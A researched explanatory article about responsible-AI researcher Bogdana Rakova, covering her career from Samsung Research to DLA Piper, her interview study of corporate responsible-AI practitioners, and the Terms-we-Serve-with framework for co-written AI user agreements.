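# Bogdana Rakova: career and work in responsible AI

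## Career from Samsung Research to DLA Piper

Bogdana Rakova, who also goes by Bobi, is a Bulgarian-born computer scientist whose work concerns how artificial intelligence affects people. She started out as an engineer, and at Samsung's research arm in California she helped invent a wristband that recognises hand gestures by shining light into the wrist. She then moved into responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture. She later became a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and then joined the law firm DLA Piper. Her best-known works are an interview study of people who do responsible-AI work inside companies and Terms-we-Serve-with, a framework for writing user agreements with the people they affect.

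Responsible AI usually means work, inside organisations or around them, to find, prevent and answer for the harms that AI systems cause. Algorithmic harm is damage to people's lives that results from how an organisation builds, deploys and uses an automated system. Mozilla Foundation's *A reflection on 2022 and the work of Mozilla's Senior Trustworthy AI* (2022) reports an example that the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who held a Mozilla fellowship alongside Rakova, gave in a conversation with the Dalai Lama. She said that facial recognition software used in processing immigration and refugee records is almost 100 per cent accurate with white faces but makes significant errors with people of colour.

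An algorithmic audit systematically examines an automated system and its effects against stated criteria. To audit image-analysis software, for example, an auditor might run photographs of people with different skin colours through it, count the mistakes for each group, and check whether the gap between groups exceeds a limit she set beforehand.

### From Sofia to Samsung

According to her Mozilla Foundation fellowship profile, Rakova's early life in post-communist Bulgaria influenced her to investigate how AI can strengthen civil society and democracy. That is a plausible motive, though it doesn't explain how she arrived at the particular problems she chose. Stanford Law School's 2023 speaker biography, *Bogdana (Bobi) Rakova*, describes her as a "computer scientist by training". Neither that biography nor her Mozilla profile names a university, and neither does *Bogdana Rakova*, her page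 at Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation.

According to a copy of her LinkedIn profile on an Icebreaker Labs site, a second-hand record that calls for some caution, Rakova developed C and C++ software in Sofia from March 2011 to April 2013. She later moved to California. According to the Mozilla Foundation, she co-founded a company that combined AI with manufacturing, and she built AI models at Silicon Valley labs for over four years. One of those labs was Singularity University, which despite its name does not grant degrees and runs courses and start-up programmes about fast-moving technologies. Mozilla's profile does not name the manufacturing company or give dates for any of this.

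Rakova was a senior machine learning research engineer on Samsung's Think Tank Team, which began in May 2012 as a group inside Samsung Research America. Pranav Mistry's *Think Tank Team*, a page on the website of one of Rakova's co-authors, lists members from fields including industrial design and physics. Some of their projects were ready for mass production, and others would take many years. Samsung says the team is based in Mountain View and that its purpose is to bring the company new business opportunities.

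Rakova's one published paper from this period, written with Santiago Ortega-Avila, Sajid Sadi and Mistry, shows what the job involved. *Non-invasive optical detection of hand gestures* (Ortega-Avila et al., 2015), presented at a conference in Singapore in March 2015, proposed a way of recognising gestures with light. The paper is only two pages long, but a Samsung Electronics patent, *Optical detection and analysis of internal body tissues*, describes what appears to be the same technique at much greater length. The patent lists Ortega-Avila, Sadi and Rakova as inventors, and its first filing was on 19 January 2015, seven weeks before the conference.

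The device is a wristband with LEDs and light sensors facing the skin. The LEDs send near-infrared light into the wrist, where tendons, muscle and bone scatter it. When the wearer moves a finger, the tissue shifts and changes the pattern of scattered light, which software matches to a known gesture.

Some sensors sit close to a diode and detect the light that bounces back, while others sit further round the wrist and detect light that has passed through the tissue, so together they pick up movement at different depths. Much of the difficulty was that nobody puts a watch on in exactly the same place twice. Even a slight slip changes the readings, and wrists differ from person to person. The inventors had each wearer make a few set gestures at the start, and used the forearm bones as a fixed frame of reference to locate the band. The band could then send the gestures it recognised to another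 device.

The US patent office granted that patent in July 2019. In September 2021 it granted a related one, *Optical detection and analysis of bone* (Ortega Avila, Rakova and Sadi, 2021), which covers detecting a wearer's bone structure from deflected signals. By then Rakova had been publishing on a quite different subject for two years.

### Accenture, the Partnership on AI and IEEE 7010

*Bogdana Rakova*, her publication list in the computer-science bibliography dblp, shows the change of subject. It has nothing for the four years after the gesture paper, then three preprints in 2019. The one with Nick DePalma is still half engineering and uses a type of neural network to detect minority reports in refugees' community journalism. She wrote another with Laura Kahn on "dynamic algorithmic service agreements", a theme she returned to at Mozilla. She wrote the third, on human self-determination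 within algorithmic systems, with Rumman Chowdhury, and the two wrote together several times over the next two years. The reason her interests changed isn't clear from the list, and a gap in publications is normal enough for an engineer whose employer wants patents.

Rakova worked on Accenture's Responsible AI team. Data & Society credits her with leading algorithmic audits across financial services and social media companies. It names no clients and reports no findings, which is common with consulting work, so outsiders cannot judge what the audits changed. Her start date is also uncertain. Icebreaker Labs lists her as research manager from November 2021 to February 2022. Those dates probably cover only her last title there, since a later Stanford biography describes her as a data scientist on the same team.

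She was also a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies set up in 2016 to work with universities and civil-society groups. Her profiles give no years for this fellowship either. Her publications from around this time address the difficulty organisations have in acting on the ethical principles they announce for AI. She wrote about this with Daniel Schiff and three other researchers in 2020. The interview study of practitioners, with Chowdhury, Jingying Yang and Henriette Cramer, came out as a preprint the same year and in a journal in 2021.

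Rakova also approached this problem through technical standards. IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, publishes standards that manufacturers and software companies use across the industry. According to Stanford Law School's *Bogdana Rakova*, a speaker biography later than the 2023 one, she was a lead contributor to IEEE 7010, a "recommended practice" for judging how autonomous and intelligent systems affect people's well-being. An IEEE recommended practice gives engineers guidance rather than the mandatory requirements of a full standard, so companies don't have to follow IEEE 7010.

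Such a document is meant to get product teams to consider whether their system leaves people better or worse off, not only whether it works. The title of a 2020 paper by Marek Havrda and Rakova goes further, proposing well-being assessment as a basis for putting ethical and rights-based principles for AI into practice. It is hard to tell how much of IEEE 7010 is Rakova's own work, because working groups write these documents and "lead contributor" could mean anything from drafting whole chapters to steering the discussion.

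Before 2022, Rakova also held a fellowship with the venture fund Amplified Partners. She was also a mentor in Assembly, a programme on the ethics and governance of AI that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society ran with the MIT Media Lab.

### The Mozilla fellowship, 2022–2024

On 1 March 2022 the Mozilla Foundation announced its first cohort of Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI. "Trustworthy AI" is Mozilla's preferred phrase for much the same field that companies call responsible AI. There were six fellows, each with up to two years to pursue a project of their own:

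- Abeba Birhane planned to audit the large datasets that AI developers commonly use.
- Apryl Williams, a scholar of technology and race, was to study racialised algorithms on dating platforms.
- Amber Sinha, who headed India's Centre for Internet and Society, would work on a regulatory framework for transparency.
- Lori Regattieri from Brazil was to look at AI and climate justice.
- Neema Iyer, the founder of a feminist technology collective in Kampala, would write practical guidance for organisations that want to pool and look after data together.
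- Rakova was the only one of the six whom Mozilla introduced as an engineer.

Rakova proposed exploring computational contracts, also called computable contracts, which are agreements whose terms a computer can process. With an ordinary contract, a user who wants to know whether a company has kept a promise about its AI system mostly has to trust the company. If the promise is written in code, a program may be able to check it. The Mozilla Foundation calls this "transparency-through-verification" and lists an open-source prototype among the things she was building. The approach can only work for promises precise enough for a machine to test, which excludes many things people want from a company, such as fair treatment or a proper hearing for a complaint.

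Within weeks of starting, Rakova gave a more personal account of the problem in *computer says no*, a Mozilla Foundation post from April 2022. She describes running into an automated refusal for the first time. It did her no harm, but it bothered her that she could not tell what would happen to a report if she sent one, or who would decide about it. A general support address looked to her "like a black hole". She then turns to the contracts between people and technology companies, and calls the click that accepts a company's terms "perhaps the most falsely given form of consent". The complaint behind her fellowship, as she puts it in the post, is as much about having nobody to answer you as about the technology. The post doesn't explain why she left industry.

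Over the first year the project grew from contract software into Terms-we-Serve-with, which the Mozilla Foundation says she developed with her peers. She also began to focus on the people who build AI products, reasoning that they can make their systems more robust and open to human oversight. A highlight of 2022 was a workshop with the makers of Kwanele, a South African app for reporting gender-based violence.

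By September 2023 she was mentoring start-ups that worked on ChatGPT-like models for gender equity and healthcare, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2023). She had also led a workshop on prototyping social norms and agreements at Mozilla's Responsible AI Challenge. In the same review she calls the power dynamic between individuals and the companies that use algorithmic decision-making "deeply broken". Both reviews are a funder's accounts of its own programme, so they are better evidence of what Rakova did than of whether her work led any start-up to change its product. In December 2023, near the end of the fellowship, she launched the Speculative Friction Initiative, which uses design and fiction to explore where generative AI systems should slow people down.

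### DLA Piper and Data & Society

The fellowship ended in March 2024, if the dates from Icebreaker Labs are right, and two months later Rakova joined DLA Piper, a global law firm. She became an affiliate of Data & Society in the same month. The law firm job fit her earlier work, as she had spent two years on contracts and consent and had consulted legal practitioners, among others, for her Mozilla project.

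According to Data & Society, her work at the firm centres on legal red teaming and safety guardrails. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that the failures can be fixed. Guardrails are checks that stop an AI system from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. Data & Society also says she builds tools and programmes for practitioners who work on high-risk AI systems in healthcare, education and law.

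Her exact title is less clear. Data & Society lists her as a senior data scientist on DLA Piper's Global Responsible AI team, while Stanford Law School lists her as a senior LLM engineer on the firm's Innovation Trust and Safety team (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Neither page is dated. The Stanford biography is on the website of a conference on AI and law under the United Nations' AI for Good platform. DLA Piper's *UN AI for Good Law Track Conference* (2025) gives the conference date as 9 April 2025, so the biography is most likely from the first months of that year. The Data & Society page can't be older than her affiliation, which began in May 2024, and could well be newer than the Stanford one.

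"Senior data scientist" also matches the title that Icebreaker Labs gives for the job she took in May 2024. She may therefore have become an LLM engineer by early 2025, while Data & Society kept the older title on its page. The firm may also use two names for roughly the same job, or she may have changed title again since. For late 2026, the safest description is that Rakova holds a senior technical post at DLA Piper, where she tests AI systems and works to make them safer, and that she remains an affiliate of Data & Society.

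## What responsible-AI staff need from their companies

While Rakova was at Accenture and the Partnership on AI, technology companies were publishing AI principles and looking for people to act on them. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), she and three colleagues asked some of those people how their work was going. They found that people who wanted to fix an AI system often had to change their company first. Her co-authors were Jingying Yang of the Partnership on AI, Henriette Cramer of Spotify and Rumman Chowdhury, who led responsible AI at Accenture.

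### Twenty-six interviews

The team interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations. Twenty-one lived in the United States, and the others were in Britain, Australia, Denmark and Japan. The researchers found them through referrals from other interviewees. To qualify, a person had to work closely with product, policy or legal teams, have a direct effect on machine-learning products, and do at least some responsible-AI work. The team left out people who did only research. The interviewees' jobs ranged from engineering and product management to law, human resources and sales.

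The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that everyone answered the same core questions but the interviewer could follow up on their answers. Most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The questions covered how the work had started, who was accountable for mistakes, what the company rewarded, and what an ideal set-up would look like. Interviewees could decline to be recorded. The researchers recorded 11 interviews and relied on notes for the other 15, and several interviewees asked to check those notes. The researchers then grouped similar remarks into themes.

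Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked on responsible AI alone. Eleven volunteered their time on top of their paid jobs. Some volunteers didn't know how to present the work in their performance reviews, and a few interviewees described stress. Some interviewees had left their employers by October 2020, about a year after the interviews. Rakova and her colleagues treat the departures only as a subject for further study, which is sensible because people change jobs for many reasons.

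### Four questions for a company

The researchers grouped the interviewees' responses under four questions that a company must be able to answer. For each question, they separated the prevalent practice, which interviewees described most often, from emerging practices, which fewer described. They also reported aspirational answers, which interviewees gave when asked to imagine an ideal future.

| Question | Prevalent | Emerging | Aspirational |
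|---|---|---|---|
| When do we act? | After pressure from the press or regulators | Reviews and staff training before trouble starts | A company-wide process for anticipating risks |
| How do we measure success? | Revenue, clicks and user growth | Some measures of responsible-AI risk | Effects on society count in product targets and staff evaluations |
| Which structures do we rely on? | Nobody is sure whose job it is | Review boards and new roles added to existing teams | Checks built into all product work |
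| How do we resolve tensions? | Individuals use their own judgement and contacts | Company-wide incentives, often too rigid to reward the work | Decisions follow the company's mission, down to each person's goals |

The label "emerging" is slightly misleading because the team interviewed people only once, so it could tell that a practice was less common but not that it was spreading.

Most interviewees described companies that acted only when outsiders forced them to. Practitioners learned to use the fear of exposure, and some would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. In several companies, management set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be released.

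Most interviewees found it hard to measure the success of their work. Product teams track numbers such as clicks and new users, which don't capture prevented harms. Some practitioners therefore argued that problems are much cheaper to fix before launch than after. Others thought misleading metrics did more damage than having no metrics. A few worked at companies that had begun to reward internal teaching and investigations. In interviewees' ideal future, performance reviews would also recognise qualitative work.

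Whether anyone listened to a concern often depended on the seniority of the person who raised it. One data scientist, a volunteer, had seen ethical problems but said that more senior people made the decisions. Some other companies had created ways to escalate concerns to management, or had given someone a responsible-AI role across several product groups. Most interviewees wanted a mandatory review before any new feature was released. One suggested a separate operations role to keep checking a system after release.

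Unlike the other emerging answers, the one on tensions leads away from what the interviewees wanted. At the prevalent stage, an employee who sees a conflict between a deadline and a possible harm has to settle it herself, which is tiring and unreliable but leaves her some discretion. A company that replaces her discretion with standard incentives relieves her of that burden but also decides what counts as good work. Interviewees said that these incentives favoured technically complex solutions even when the complexity was unnecessary, and that research and product teams struggled to justify responsible-AI projects under them. Organisational inertia then keeps the incentives in place, so more formal management can leave a company further from its goal than before.

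### An illustration: bias found before a launch

Suppose a data scientist at a lender is testing a model that scores loan applications, two weeks before launch. She notices that it rejects women more often than men with the same income and repayment history.

Suppose an employee finds signs of bias in a model at a company in the prevalent stage. No journalist or regulator has contacted the company, so nobody feels any need to act. She runs more tests in the evenings because looking for bias isn't part of her job. Her manager judges the launch by its date and the number of new customers, and her finding improves neither. When she asks who can hold the model back, the product, legal and engineering teams each think one of the others decides. The outcome then depends on whom she knows. If a vice-president trusts her, the launch may be delayed by a month. Otherwise the model ships, and she has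 to explain at her annual review why her own project is late.

At the aspirational stage, she might never have discovered the gap in rejection rates, because a compulsory review would have compared the rates much earlier. If the review had missed the gap, the product team would fail to meet one of its own targets by launching with it. She would know which reviewer to call, and that reviewer would have time for the problem. The sales director might still object to a delay. But the company's leaders would already have turned its stated values into goals for the sales team as well, so she wouldn't need a powerful friend to win the argument and could spend the two weeks working on the model.

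Rakova and her colleagues based this second kind of company on what practitioners wished for, not on a company they had observed. Some of those wishes may conflict or be too expensive.

### The workshop and its veto

The researchers took their early results to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. They don't name the event, but it was very probably *How we organize shapes the work that we do* (2020), a session that Rakova, Yang and Chowdhury ran at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Thirteen groups of four to six people each received a description of a fictional AI company at the prevalent stage and worked out on a whiteboard what could change it. Four recommendations came out of this:

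1. Create a veto. Before asking how to make a system fair, a company should ask whether to build it at all. People at many levels should be able to stop it, from employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. Nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop.
2. Combine pressure from inside and outside. Insiders have more information, while outsiders can form coalitions and needn't fear for their jobs.
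3. Open channels of communication between staff, leaders, boards and the people a system affects. One group suggested regular town-hall meetings on the company's values.
4. Plan for the measures to depend on each other. Employees won't speak frankly at a town hall, for instance, if the company can punish them for it.

The veto is the boldest of these and the least worked out. If nobody can overrule a decision to stop, a mistaken one can't be corrected. It would also be a large change from current practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI developers have internal panels that deliberate on how to design and review new systems. But Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that formal review boards were still fairly rare and often lacked clear authority.

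In *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity* (2021), a post for the Partnership on AI, Rakova later called on people outside the large companies to support practitioners inside them. Google had recently fired Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its Ethical AI team, amid continuing controversy over the dismissal of her former colleague Timnit Gebru.

The conference session also drew on aviation, where the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a team of eight to twelve experts after an accident and their findings go to the whole industry. Several interviewees wanted AI companies to learn from one another's failures in a similar way. Six years later, Deng and colleagues still found no robust mechanism for doing so.

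### Why principles stall

In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), Schiff, Rakova and colleagues noted that more than 20 firms had issued principles or similar documents by 2019, many of them too vague to guide anyone's daily work. Some critics regard such documents as public relations. Schiff and his co-authors thought this might be partly true of some firms, but they preferred to see a company more charitably, as a set of competing groups with mixed motives.

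"Principles to Practices for Responsible AI: Closing the Gap" offers five explanations for the gap between principle and practice. One is that AI affects more of life than engineers usually examine. A team may check a video recommender for bias and still miss its effect on political polarisation. Another is that responsibility is divided. Engineers answer for product quality and managers for revenue, so nobody may be responsible for the effect on society.

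Professional training makes this worse. An engineer has to choose some numerical measure of fairness, while a social scientist may propose reforms to the whole economy that no engineer could carry out. There are also too many tools. An earlier review had counted 106 tools and methods, many of which lacked practical instructions or enough testing. Companies also tend to separate technical staff from the people who consider ethics. An advisory board that rarely meets the engineers may ban a system that the engineers could have modified.

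The interviews support the point about responsibility especially well. One interviewee reported that when people raised algorithmic fairness at work, the reaction was "Whose job is this?"

As a remedy, Schiff and his co-authors propose impact assessment, which governments have long used to judge the effects of policies. Developers list the ways a system could help or harm people, consult users and others it affects, choose indicators, collect data and change the system in response. They repeat this process for as long as the system is in use. If air pollution were a concern, for example, they would measure whether it had gone up or down. A good framework, in the paper's terms, is broad, operationalizable (it turns goals into specific actions), flexible, iterative, guided and participatory. The paper also recommends adding philosophers, ethnographers or policy scholars to development teams,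 where they and the engineers can learn each other's language.

The paper's method is modeled on the well-being assessment in IEEE 7010, which the authors disclose they helped develop. They admit that guidance is the weak point, because no table can match every harm to a repair. Their case on AI in forest restoration is a useful demonstration of how an assessment might run, but it doesn't test whether the method reduces harm.

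In *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, Havrda and Rakova (2020) extended the idea to eight themes common to many sets of AI principles, including privacy, accountability and safety. They imagine a company whose AI assistant suggests games and stories to parents. The assistant could help children in disadvantaged families, but it could also reduce the time parents and children spend together. The company would work with parents, nurseries, regulators and civil-society groups to identify such effects, measure them before and after release, and revise the list as new ones appeared. One measure might be whether users know which personal data the assistant collects. Havrda and Rakova warn that people tend to game metrics, and they present the assessment as an addition to other methods. They also want governments and civil-rights groups to share testing facilities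 with developers. The company and its metrics are hypothetical, so this proposal is also untested.

Both proposals face a problem identified in the interview study. An impact assessment requires staff, money and access to the people affected, and a company that leaves responsible AI to volunteers provides little of these. Such a company would have to change its incentives before it could do the assessment properly.

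### What later research confirms and revises

The interview study cannot show how common its findings were across the industry. People tend to refer researchers to colleagues they know and often agree with, so the sample may exaggerate how widely practitioners shared a view. Everyone interviewed did responsible-AI work, so the study does not include the reasons of managers who had turned such work down. The authors also worked in the field, which probably helped interviewees trust them, but it gave them a stake in concluding that companies should support people like themselves. The interviews took place in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

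The review by Deng and colleagues, which covers studies published from 2019 to August 2025, including Rakova's, is the best check on how well the findings have lasted. In the earlier studies, practitioners mostly improvised, and many did no fairness testing. Since about 2023, researchers have found more dedicated roles, established testing procedures and formal internal policies. Some companies now count documentation towards staff performance targets. So the practices that Rakova and her colleagues called emerging have spread, and their figures for lone workers and volunteers are best read as describing 2019.

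Priorities have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often put responsible AI behind other AI development. Teams are understaffed, some roles are insecure, and practitioners burn out. Start-ups find it even harder. Regulation, or the expectation of it, remains a strong argument for funding, which fits the earlier picture of companies acting under outside pressure. The review shares some of the 2021 study's weaknesses. Most of its studies rely on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft.

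Some quantitative evidence now supports the claim that leadership matters. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, found that the odds of a manager taking a given responsible-AI step were between 1.94 and 4.42 times as high where leaders were committed to responsible AI. Managers also took more action where companies had written principles and policies. That doesn't refute Schiff and his co-authors, because companies that write principles may differ in other ways from those that don't.

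The stress that a few interviewees mentioned in 2019 also seems less likely to have been specific to that group, because practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described emotional and moral fatigue from repeatedly raising concerns about fairness. Women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when their teams implicitly expected them to speak for inclusion.

Two papers from 2026 give more reason to worry about formal processes that miss their purpose. *Engaged AI Governance* describes a "last mile" between a company's policies and its development teams, who may comply only superficially with rules imposed on them. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, a study of 70 ethics workshops, found that some participants saw ethics as an obstacle to their goals, often because they had just come from a compulsory ethics training or review that disappointed them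 or gave advice they couldn't use. A few of Rakova's interviewees were enthusiastic about their companies' training programmes, but they already worked on responsible AI, and colleagues who don't may experience the same training differently.

That difference matters more now that companies give responsible-AI duties to people who never asked for them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) calls these people "non-champions" and notes that it is unclear whether methods for supporting champions work for them. Less is also known about the newest technology, because most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern older, predictive systems. The reviewers call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

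## Rewriting the terms of service with the people affected

Most people who use an AI product deal with the company only through its terms of service, the standard contract they accept with a click. From 2019, Rakova looked for ways for users to check, challenge and help write that contract. This led to Terms-we-Serve-with (TwSw), which she developed with Renee Shelby, a responsible-innovation researcher at Google, and Megan Ma, a legal scholar at Stanford Law School.

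### Why a click is not consent

Terms of service are contracts of adhesion, in which one side sets the terms and the other can only accept or reject them. *Terms-we-Serve-with* (2023), Rakova, Shelby and Ma's main paper on the framework, contrasts this with mutual assent, the older idea that both parties understand a bargain and agree to it. Users know they gain access to the product but seldom know what they give up.

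The paper draws on the legal scholar Mark Lemley to describe how little now counts as agreement. Software buyers once agreed to a licence by tearing open the packaging. Later they clicked a button, and on some websites visiting the page is enough. Companies also revise their terms often and unilaterally, according to Oxford Law Blogs, which describes a collection of 861 terms of use from 50 platforms between 1999 and 2025, or about 17 versions per platform. Yet US courts increasingly treat such terms as enforceable, according to Language Interaction Lab's *TermSight* (2026). Under the "duty to read", people who sign a contract are responsible for having read and understood it.

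Rakova and her co-authors also object that many agreements stop users from holding the company liable when a product fails, that the agreements deal with privacy but rarely with discrimination, and that some prevent researchers and journalists from auditing the system. Some of the people affected had no part in accepting the terms, such as students whose university imposes exam-proctoring software.

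### Scripts that check the algorithm

Rakova first proposed a remedy while she was at Accenture. *Dynamic Algorithmic Service Agreements Perspective* (Rakova and Kahn, 2019) lists five faults in terms of service. The terms don't adapt as people change, and companies write them before anyone knows how the algorithm will affect a particular user. They don't connect users' data with the results those users get. A user who dislikes a new term can usually only leave the service, and the terms take little account of the needs of particular towns or communities.

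They proposed a set of small programs, or scripts, on an open-source platform. Each script would check an AI system's output for some property, ideally on the user's own device. Both the company and outsiders could write scripts, and users would choose which ones to run and adjust their settings.

Rakova and Kahn applied this to a recommender system, the kind of software that suggests films or news articles. Suppose a woman has watched crime dramas for years and now wants comedies. One script would estimate how much effort she must make before the system detects the change, and warn her if the effort passed a set limit. Another would try to identify her by combining the recommendations with other data available online. Because it runs on her device, it can check the result against her real identity, and a match would suggest that the company hadn't properly anonymised her data. A school board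 might add a script that checks whether the recommendations suit its pupils' ages.

The two authors wanted the scripts to supplement terms of service, not replace them, and left prototypes to future work. The plan's weakness is that a script can warn a user but can't make anyone respond to her. Terms-we-Serve-with keeps the idea of checking by computer and adds people who negotiate the terms and deal with complaints.

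### The five dimensions

The framework began as a short manifesto in June 2022. In *Terms-we-Serve-with*, Rakova, Ma and Shelby (2022) illustrated it with MetaForest, an invented company that restores ecosystems with drones and machine learning and helps landowners sell carbon credits. They named five dimensions: co-constitution, productive friction, veto power, verification and accountability. By 2023 the last three had become refusal, complaint and disclosure-centred mediation. A Mozilla Foundation post about the framework lists questions a company should discuss under each dimension before it builds, buys or releases a system.

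Co-constitution means writing the agreement with the people it affects. The company identifies these people, including those who might be affected without ever using the system, and pays them to help draft the agreement. It gives priority to groups that already face systemic inequality. The agreement would state what the system is for and how the company will respond if the system harms someone. At MetaForest, local workshops would also have to approve every later change, which is a large concession because the company could no longer rewrite the contract alone.

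Under friction, a company looks for conflicts between the people involved and for problems caused by system failures. MetaForest gives outside groups open-source tools to monitor its effects on the land, so that they can dispute its claims with their own data. The company has to ask how a failure would affect each group differently. Its agreement would disclose known ways the system can fail, and might commit it to deliberate pauses, such as a warning before a user shares sensitive data. Rakova later explored such pauses in her Speculative Friction Initiative.

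The third dimension changed most between versions. It was first called veto power, and MetaForest's agreement specified when the company must retire a model, for example if changes in the ecosystem had made it biased. The 2023 paper replaces veto power with refusal, meaning that people can decline the terms or the system at any time, not only when they sign up. A company must ask what user feedback would give humans enough oversight of the AI. It would write opt-outs into the agreement, along with collective measures such as community-led audits and bug bounties (rewards for people who find faults).

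Retiring a model protects everyone it affects, while an opt-out may protect only the person who uses it. Refusal also has little value to someone with no alternative. The authors recognise this and say refusal should come with a search for fairer options. A student who refuses proctoring software, for instance, needs another way to sit the exam.

Complaint is the dimension closest to Rakova's own experience. In her April 2022 Mozilla Foundation post, she described an automated refusal from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. A friend with access had offered to take requests, and Rakova asked for a picture of the system's "feelings for environmental degradation". The system replied that her request might break the content policy, but didn't specify which part. She lacked contestability, which scholars define as people's ability to challenge a machine's predictions. In *Engaging on Responsible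 AI terms* (2023), Rakova extends the term to the whole life of a system, including the data behind it.

A company that took complaints seriously would set up a clear way to report harms and let a trusted outside body receive the reports. It would have to ask what prevents its own staff from hearing complaints. Its terms of service would tell users how to report a harm and what response to expect.

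Disclosure-centred mediation comes from medicine, where patients and doctors often both want an explanation and an apology after an error. The company would first have to decide what to disclose and to whom. It would then tell users where it uses AI and what could go wrong. If harm occurred, it would acknowledge its part and enter mediation, in which an impartial person chosen by both sides helps them reach a settlement. The terms of service would offer this process, whereas companies now mostly use them to limit their liability. Rakova and her co-authors accept that, beyond an apology, justice needs resources, laws and some guarantee that the harm won't recur.

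### Computable contracts and the prototype

Rakova's Mozilla project began with computable contracts. She and Ma, who studies how code might serve as a legal language, led a session on them at Mozilla's 2022 festival. According to MozFest's *The role of licenses in Trustworthy AI* (2022), the aim at that point was still to explore what types of contract people could create.

The manifesto distinguishes computable contracts, which check whether a party is keeping its promises, from the "smart contracts" already used in carbon markets, which carry out transactions. At MetaForest, a computable contract would run on each recommendation the algorithm made about a landowner's carbon credits.

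Suppose MetaForest promises that its estimate for any plot will be at least 90 per cent of the figure from a public formula. If the formula gives 100 tonnes of carbon for one farm and the algorithm gives 80, the program flags a breach. It can do this for thousands of farms at almost no cost. But if the formula itself undervalues the trees that small farmers usually grow, the program will keep approving unfair estimates. The manifesto therefore adds a way for farmers to question estimates themselves.

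Her Mozilla Foundation fellowship profile, *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*, mentions an open-source prototype, but if she released it, it isn't easy to find. The 2023 paper recommends open-source tools for reporting harm but presents none, and most of its detail is about workshops, complaints and mediation. So the computational part of the framework is still a proposal.

### The sample clauses

In October 2023, after a public backlash against changes to Zoom's terms of service, Rakova published sample clauses on a Stanford Law School blog. They show most clearly what a TwSw agreement might look like, and a close reading reveals problems that the broader framework can leave vague.

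In the complaint clause, the company tells users to report harms and promises that an independent outside forum will review their reports. Rakova leaves the forum's name blank for the company to fill in. She sets no deadline for the review and doesn't say whether the company must accept the forum's findings.

Another clause sends all disputes to "arbitration or mediation". A mediator helps the two sides agree, while an arbitrator usually imposes a decision that is hard to appeal. Many American companies already require arbitration, which keeps their customers out of court. The 2023 paper argues only for mediation, but the sample clause would let a company choose arbitration instead.

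The liability clause is the hardest to assess. It frees the company from paying for indirect, incidental, punitive and similar damages where there is "no demonstrable harm, either indirect or direct, shown". A typical clause excludes such damages even when harm is shown, so Rakova's wording gives users a chance to recover them. But it doesn't specify who has to show the harm. On an ordinary reading, the user would have to, because people who claim damages generally have to prove their case.

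Proving harm could be very difficult. A man of 60 might suspect that a recruitment site is hiding vacancies from older applicants, but he can see only his own list. The company has the lists he would need to prove it, and the clause doesn't give him access to them. The company also gives up little under the clause, since a user who can't show harm probably wouldn't win damages anyway. A stronger clause might oblige the company to hand over the relevant records, or to disprove the harm once a user had produced reasonable evidence of it. This is an analysis of the wording, not a statement of law, and the rules on proof differ between countries.

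The last two clauses let users negotiate through a third-party tool, even over liability, and negotiate again as circumstances change. If users refuse a term, the company will ask them why and use the answers to improve its systems. Neither clause requires the company to accept any request. It's also unclear whether users who refuse a term can keep using the service, which is probably what they would most want to know.

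### The Kwanele workshop

The framework's one documented trial involved Kwanele – Bringing Women Justice, a South African organisation that helps women and children report gender-based violence and pursue the cases in court. Leonora Tima founded it after a young relative was killed in 2020. In Mozilla's *Making trustworthy chatbots to support women plagued by violence and abuse*, she said that some high-school pupils relied on Facebook for information about the legal system, and that people who posted there about abuse had faced defamation cases.

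Kwanele wanted a chatbot that could explain the law in everyday language. The grant description, Grand Challenges' *Kwanele Chat Bot*, outlines a plan to connect OpenAI's GPT-4 to services such as WhatsApp. The team envisioned the chatbot as a legal analyst, crisis social worker and mental health therapist. Mistakes in any of these roles carry serious risks. Tima also pointed out that many language models suit first-language English speakers, while South Africa has 11 main languages.

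Fifteen experts met online to apply the framework to this plan. They included Kwanele's own team, academics, policymakers and people from civil society. The participants split into five groups, one for each dimension, and each group spent an hour on questions about an imagined future for the chatbot. Rakova and colleagues then sorted the discussions into five findings:

1. User agreements should present realistic scenarios instead of a single yes-or-no choice.
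2. People harmed by the system need clear ways to take the matter further, and these should suit different identities and communities.
3. Staff should confirm a complaint, recognise and acknowledge the problem, and follow up with the person.
4. The interface should show compassion and encourage self-care.
5. Frontline workers who handle reports need better communication with the product team.

According to another Mozilla Foundation post, participants said that a chatbot could make someone feel alienated if it failed to understand her. They wanted the chatbot to tell users that it was automated and offer to connect them with local social workers. They also discussed the difficult question of which data to share with the police.

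These are sensible ideas, but an hour's discussion can't show that any of them works. Nobody compared the chatbot with and without the changes, or measured whether users understood an agreement better. The experts came from a Mozilla working group in which Kwanele was a project (MozFest, 2023), so they were likely to be sympathetic. The paper's description of the experts doesn't mention survivors of violence, whom co-constitution is supposed to bring in. The paper reports that Kwanele has since taken steps towards putting the ideas into practice, but doesn't specify them.

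### From Kwanele to GRIT

By July 2024 Kwanele had become Gender Rights in Tech (GRIT). Julius (2024) reports in *GRIT introduces AI chatbot to UCT staff and students* that the team demonstrated the chatbot at the University of Cape Town and asked the audience to find faults in its answers. The app then had nearly 3,000 subscribers, most of whom had joined in the previous two days after a TikTok video went viral.

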